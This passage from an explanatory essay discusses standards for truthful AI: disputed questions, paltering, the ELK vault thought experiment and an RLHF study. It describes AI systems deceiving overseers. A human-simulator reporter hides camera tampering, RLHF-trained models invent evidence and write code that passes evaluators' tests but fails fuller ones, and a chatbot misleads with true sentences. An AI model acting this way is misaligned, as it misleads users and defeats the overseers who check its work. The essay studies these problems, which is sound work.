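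As a final safeguard, the rules would apply only to AI, so people could still argue against a ruling themselves. This protection weakens as people rely more on AI for news and research, because a claim that no chatbot will make confidently may reach few people. The rules could also spread to human speech. Evans and colleagues imagine a society that expects people to have AI assistants vouch for everything they say.

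### Disputed science and politics

These problems are worst where experts disagree or powerful groups care about the answer. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a public health agency that wanted to use AI in mid-2020 to tell people that COVID-19 was airborne. The World Health Organization had told the public in March that it was not. Judges who deferred to that advice would have condemned an AI for confidently saying that COVID-19 was airborne, which was true, and would have accepted a confident denial.

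Requiring hedged answers to unsettled questions would have helped only if the judges had recognised that the question was unsettled, and official advice suggested it was settled. The requirement would also have had a drawback, because a hedged warning about an airborne disease might have persuaded fewer people to open their windows.

Judges cannot treat every publicly disputed question as unsettled either. Many people reject evolution, but the evidence for it is not in doubt. If loud disagreement made a question unsettled, an industry could force AI systems to hedge about its products by paying people to dispute the research. Evans and colleagues suggest treating a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree. This is a better test than public opinion, but somebody has to decide whose investigation was thorough, and a body captured by one side would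 exclude its critics.

Some political and religious questions are harder still, because more evidence may not resolve them. Under some versions of the standard, an AI system could not confidently state that God exists or that God does not exist. Believers and atheists might both object that the rule stops AI from stating what they believe is true.

Judges can also lose public trust when they judge correctly. Evans and colleagues note that some of Donald Trump's supporters trusted Fox News less after it called the 2020 election for Joe Biden. They suggest two certificates. A strict one would go to systems that mostly avoid controversial subjects, and people of all views might trust it. A weaker one would allow systems to discuss such subjects with caveats, as long as they avoided egregious untruths. The certifiers would still have to decide which subjects are controversial, so the dispute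 would partly shift to that decision.

These difficulties are a reason to start with a narrow subject, and Evans and colleagues recommend small experiments before any broad regulation. Airline refunds would be a good choice because the airline writes and publishes the rule, so there is a reliable record of what was true on any date. The organisers could use that record to measure how often the judges condemn accurate answers, before letting them rule on more contentious subjects.

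## What the standard misses

An AI system can meet the standard and still wrong the people who rely on it. It can mislead them with true statements, or guess and happen to be right. It can also break the standard in ways no judge can detect.

### Misleading truths

Suppose an airline pays no bereavement refunds after travel, and a customer asks its chatbot, "If I fly tomorrow, can I claim the reduced fare afterwards?" The chatbot answers in three sentences.

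| The chatbot's reply | Why it is true | What the customer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "We offer reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family." | The airline does this for people who apply before they fly | I qualify |
| "You can send us a refund request online at any time." | The form accepts every request, though staff reject the late ones | I can apply after the trip |
| "Most people who apply after flying do so within 90 days." | They do, and the airline turns them all down | I have 90 days |

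The customer pays the full fare, applies after the trip and gets nothing. A judge who checks the sentences one at a time will find no falsehood.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from a lie of omission, in which the deceiver only keeps quiet, and from a lie of commission, which uses a false statement. In the paper's example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. While negotiating with her, the recruiter mentions that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials got interviews. Both claims are true, but Claire wrongly concludes that the recruiter has other good candidates.

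In two pilot studies and six experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that many negotiators would rather palter, meaning mislead with true statements, than lie outright. Palterers tended to focus on having told the truth, while their targets focused on having been misled. Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that participants who learned the truth judged palterers and liars equally harshly and did not want to do business with either. According to Time, more than 1,750 people took part, and over half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering.

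Those figures warrant some caution because one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors page *Living #49* lets her co-authors record who collected the data for *Artful Paltering*. The concept of paltering does not depend on the experiments, so it is useful even if the figures are wrong.

A rule against falsehoods could even encourage paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. If a developer rewards a sales assistant for selling tickets and penalises it for false statements, paltering becomes the safest way to exploit a customer's mistake. Evans and colleagues expect AI systems to get better at following rules, but also at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule.

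*Truthful AI* leaves misleading truths out of its main standard and places avoiding them under "broad truthfulness", along with being clear, cooperative and open about the limits of one's knowledge. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to do all of this, but consider it too vague to enforce, because developers would not know what the rule required and judges would struggle to apply it fairly. Under the narrower standard, a system can nearly always stay silent, so it has no general duty to volunteer a fact that would correct a false impression.

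Judges can still deal with some misleading truths through interpretation. A footnote in *Truthful AI* suggests testing a reading by asking how likely listeners think the system would be to confirm it if asked to clarify. Most people who read the airline's reply would expect the chatbot to confirm that they could claim after flying, so a judge could treat the whole reply as a false "yes". This is reasonable when the user has asked a direct question, because the reply is offered as the answer. Rogers and colleagues found that people judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question, which suggests that they see it that way too.

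Interpretation helps less when the problem is which facts a system chooses to mention. A chatbot asked to summarise an election campaign might accurately describe five scandals involving one candidate and leave out the other candidate's scandals. The reader may be badly misled, but a judge may find no particular false claim to attribute to the chatbot.

The main remedy that Evans and colleagues offer is truthfulness amplification, which means questioning a system about its own statements. A user could ask the system whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Evans and colleagues also imagine a firm of auditors with a public record of rulings on what counts as misleading. The user could ask the system whether these auditors would object to the last three minutes of conversation. If the record were clear enough, a wrong answer would be negligently false.

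However, the airline's customer has no reason to ask, because the reply seems to have settled the matter. Testers could instead show the reply to 100 people and ask whether the airline pays refunds after travel. If most answered yes, the reply would be misleading even if every sentence in it were true. Such a test would be slow and would detect only the misunderstandings that the testers had thought to ask about.

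### Falsehoods that judges cannot detect

Testers who know a refund rule can show that people have misunderstood it. On other subjects, an AI system may have information that its judges lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the example of a diamond in a vault.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, using equipment too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show under a given plan. The system then chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let it disappear and either replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

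To forecast the picture from a camera someone has tampered with, the predictor has to account for the tampering. It therefore seems to have the information the owner needs, although the forecast does not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge.

The owner could train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would have to supply the right answers for training, which they can do only when they know what happened. Two very different reporters could learn to give those answers. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

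| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera still shows a diamond | It is there | No | **Yes** |

Nobody can label the last case correctly, so the training examples come from cases like the first two, where both reporters answer correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on these examples doesn't favor an AI that tells the truth over one that tells questioners what they think is true. Mistakes in the training answers would favor the human simulator, which would reproduce them and score better than the direct translator.

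The false "yes" is a negligent falsehood, since the system had the information to avoid it. But the judges also believe the diamond is there, so they would find no breach. Comparing the system with others would not help if their developers had trained them the same way. Follow-up questions would fail too, because the human simulator would keep giving the answers people expected. Christiano and colleagues call their examples "very simple obstructions to truthful AI".

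More cameras and more attentive people would expose some of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on this, because a more capable system might find plans that fool every sensor. *Truthful AI* suggests giving judges AI assistance. People working with copies of one system could judge the next, and so on as systems improve. A varied group of AI evaluators might also cancel out one another's biases, if they did not collude or share the same error.

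If they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that simulates a human would normally raise an alarm only if a person watching the video would, so even a lone alarm could give judges reason to investigate, though it would not prove a breach. If every reporter had learned to simulate people, there would be no alarm. The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* still treats telling a safe diamond from a tampered camera as a problem to solve.

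Certification could make an undetected falsehood more harmful. Evans and colleagues accept that people who trust AI systems more will rely on them for bigger decisions, where an occasional falsehood could do more damage. They reply that preventing many small harms may outweigh this, and that people should take extra precautions when the stakes are high. Those precautions include checking the system's statements, which the vault's owner cannot do.

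### Training models to convince hurried judges

The vault is a thought experiment, but there is early evidence of a milder problem in real models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly, usually with a program rating the answers in place of people.

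Wen and colleagues used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained this model in two separate ways, once with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with a more general reward based on which chatbot replies people prefer. The other model wrote computer programs and earned a reward for programs that passed two very simple tests. A pilot study had found that people checking programs mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

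Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge the models' work from before and after RLHF. The evaluators did not know which version they were judging and earned more for correct decisions. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
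|---|---|---|
| **Questions**, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| **Questions**, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| **Programs**, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but it raised human approval of their work by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. In the first row, evaluators did worse after RLHF than if they had chosen between the two answers at random. They spent about as long on outputs produced after RLHF as on those produced before it, so they had not become lazy.

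The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence for wrong answers and to support them with more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one case, its new program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the old program.

These results show how a certifier could mistake a more persuasive model for a more accurate one. Judges like those in the first row would catch 59 out of 100 wrong answers before RLHF but only 35 afterwards, so the developer would seem to have removed two-fifths of the errors even if all 100 remained. The certifier could try to correct for missed errors by dividing the 35 by the old catch rate of 59%, but this would give an estimate of only 59 wrong answers. It would have to measure the catch rate again for each new model. The risk is greatest if developers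 train their models on the judges' own verdicts, which *Truthful AI* suggests as one use for the verdicts.

More patient judges would have caught these errors. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled the right answers to the reading questions, and full sets of tests had exposed the faulty programs. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on quick judgements. The vault's owner, by contrast, could study the video indefinitely and still be wrong. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often with their wrong answers. The study covered only two tasks and used models far weaker than today's, so its percentages are not estimates of how often current chatbots mislead people.

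The experiment does not establish that the models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that could almost perfectly detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than chance on programs from their own model.

### True statements without grounds

Some true statements are also made carelessly, like the chatbot's lucky guess about a partner airline's refund rule. The strict definition of a negligent falsehood does not cover them, but philosophers who study assertion have proposed rules that would.

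In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Paul Grice listed principles that people normally follow in conversation. One is the maxim of Quality, under which speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for. Timothy Williamson's rule in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000) is that people should assert only what they know. Jennifer Lackey, in "Norms of Assertion" (2007), requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the statement, and that the speaker make it partly for that reason.

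Lackey's best-known example is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but recognises that the scientific evidence supports it. She teaches her pupils that humans evolved. Lackey thinks the teacher does nothing wrong by asserting this without believing it.

| Case | Negligent falsehoods forbidden | Grice | Williamson | Lackey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot guesses a refund rule and is right | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
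| A chatbot repeats a rule that the airline secretly changed an hour ago | No breach | No breach | Breach, though excusable | No breach |
| A teacher who rejects evolution teaches it | No breach | Breach | Breach | No breach |

Lackey's rule is the easiest to adapt to AI. Judges who applied the first half of Grice's maxim would have to decide what a chatbot believes, and so would judges who applied Williamson's rule, because knowledge normally requires belief. Under a version of Lackey's rule, they could ask whether a competent system with the same information would have had good enough reason to make the statement. This is very close to the test for negligence, except that a statement can fail it without being false.

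Williamson has a good reason for demanding more than a high probability. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and a friend tells you, "Your ticket lost," before the result comes out. The friend is almost certainly right, but you could fairly object if you learned they had no inside information. A standard based only on the chance of error would allow the remark. The remark seems objectionable because saying it so flatly suggests that the speaker has seen the result.

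A chatbot that guesses a refund rule similarly gives the false impression that it looked the rule up. A user could expose this by asking, "How do you know?" The chatbot would then have to admit that it guessed, refuse to answer, or commit a negligent falsehood by inventing a source. Much of what is wrong with a true but groundless claim is therefore that it misleads people about its grounds.

Testers still have reason to count lucky guesses as breaches, because guessing will produce falsehoods later. If a chatbot tosses a coin to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, about 50 of its answers will be true, but they will have been chosen with no more care than the false ones.

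Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take this criticism much further in "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024). They borrow the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar tries to hide the truth, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. They argue that ChatGPT's purpose is to produce convincing text, so it is at least a "soft" bullshitter, one that is indifferent to the truth but does not necessarily intend to mislead anyone about what it is doing. If they are right, ChatGPT produces its true statements with the same indifference as its false ones, and a standard that condemns only the falsehoods misses most of the problem.

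In "Large language models and their big bullshit potential" (2024), Sarah Fisher agrees that language models can bullshit, meaning that they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true, but she argues that suitable safeguards can prevent it. Her view fits products that search for sources and models that have learned to abstain. A chatbot that reads the fare page before it answers, and declines to answer when it cannot find the rule, is not indifferent to the truth in any way that matters to a customer.

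Testers can look for indifference in a chatbot's behaviour, which avoids the difficulties of judging its beliefs. They could show it two versions of a fare page, one that allows 30 days for refunds and one that allows 90. If the chatbot gives 90 days both times, its answer does not depend on the page. *Truthful AI* uses a similar idea to define an AI lie more precisely, as a falsehood that closely follows the speaker's interests and hardly follows the facts. By that definition, many AI lies would also count as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

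### Requiring both honesty and care

A broader rule could require a system to assert only what it believes and to take reasonable care over every assertion, true or false. It would cover more kinds of misconduct, but judges could not always prove a breach.

| Conduct | Negligent falsehoods forbidden | Honesty and care required |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences that mislead a customer about refunds | No breach, unless judges find an implied false claim | The same |
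| "The diamond is there", after hidden tampering | Breach, but judges cannot detect it | Breach, but detectable only with a reliable way to read the system's knowledge |
| A wrong answer that convinces hurried judges | Breach if avoidable, and patient judges can detect it | The same |
| A lucky guess | No breach | Breach of care |
| A true statement that the system disbelieves | No breach | Breach of honesty, if judges can establish the belief |

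The case for adding an honesty standard is strongest when a system rarely states falsehoods but chooses them carefully. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a person who is accurate about everything to win trust, then tells one lie when the stakes are high. That lie would barely change an average error rate. They argue that if testers could show that a system's statements always matched its beliefs, this would be good evidence that its rare falsehoods were not chosen to do harm. A mismatch would be cause for worry even if the statement was not a negligent falsehood.

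An honesty rule can also prevent a useful answer. Suppose a medical chatbot favours a mistaken theory but gives patients the recommendation in the official guidelines. Like Lackey's teacher, it asserts something well supported that it does not believe. The rule would forbid this, although the patients are better off. The chatbot could comply by attributing the advice ("The guidelines recommend this dose"), which it can believe and a judge can check.

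Lie detectors are still unreliable, so certifiers should treat a failed honesty check only as a reason to test the system harder. They could also examine how the developer trained it, as *Truthful AI* suggests, to see whether the training rewarded lying. They would not need a theory of belief to notice, for example, that a developer had rewarded a model for convincing people who had three minutes to check its work.

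Neither half of the combined rule deals with the airline's misleading reply. The chatbot may believe all three sentences and have checked each carefully. A wider definition of honesty, which forbade trying to give people a belief the system considers false, would cover deliberate paltering. Judges would then need evidence of what the chatbot intended as well as what it believed. It would be simpler to require an airline's chatbot to answer a yes-or-no question about refunds with "yes", "no" or "I don't know" before adding anything else.
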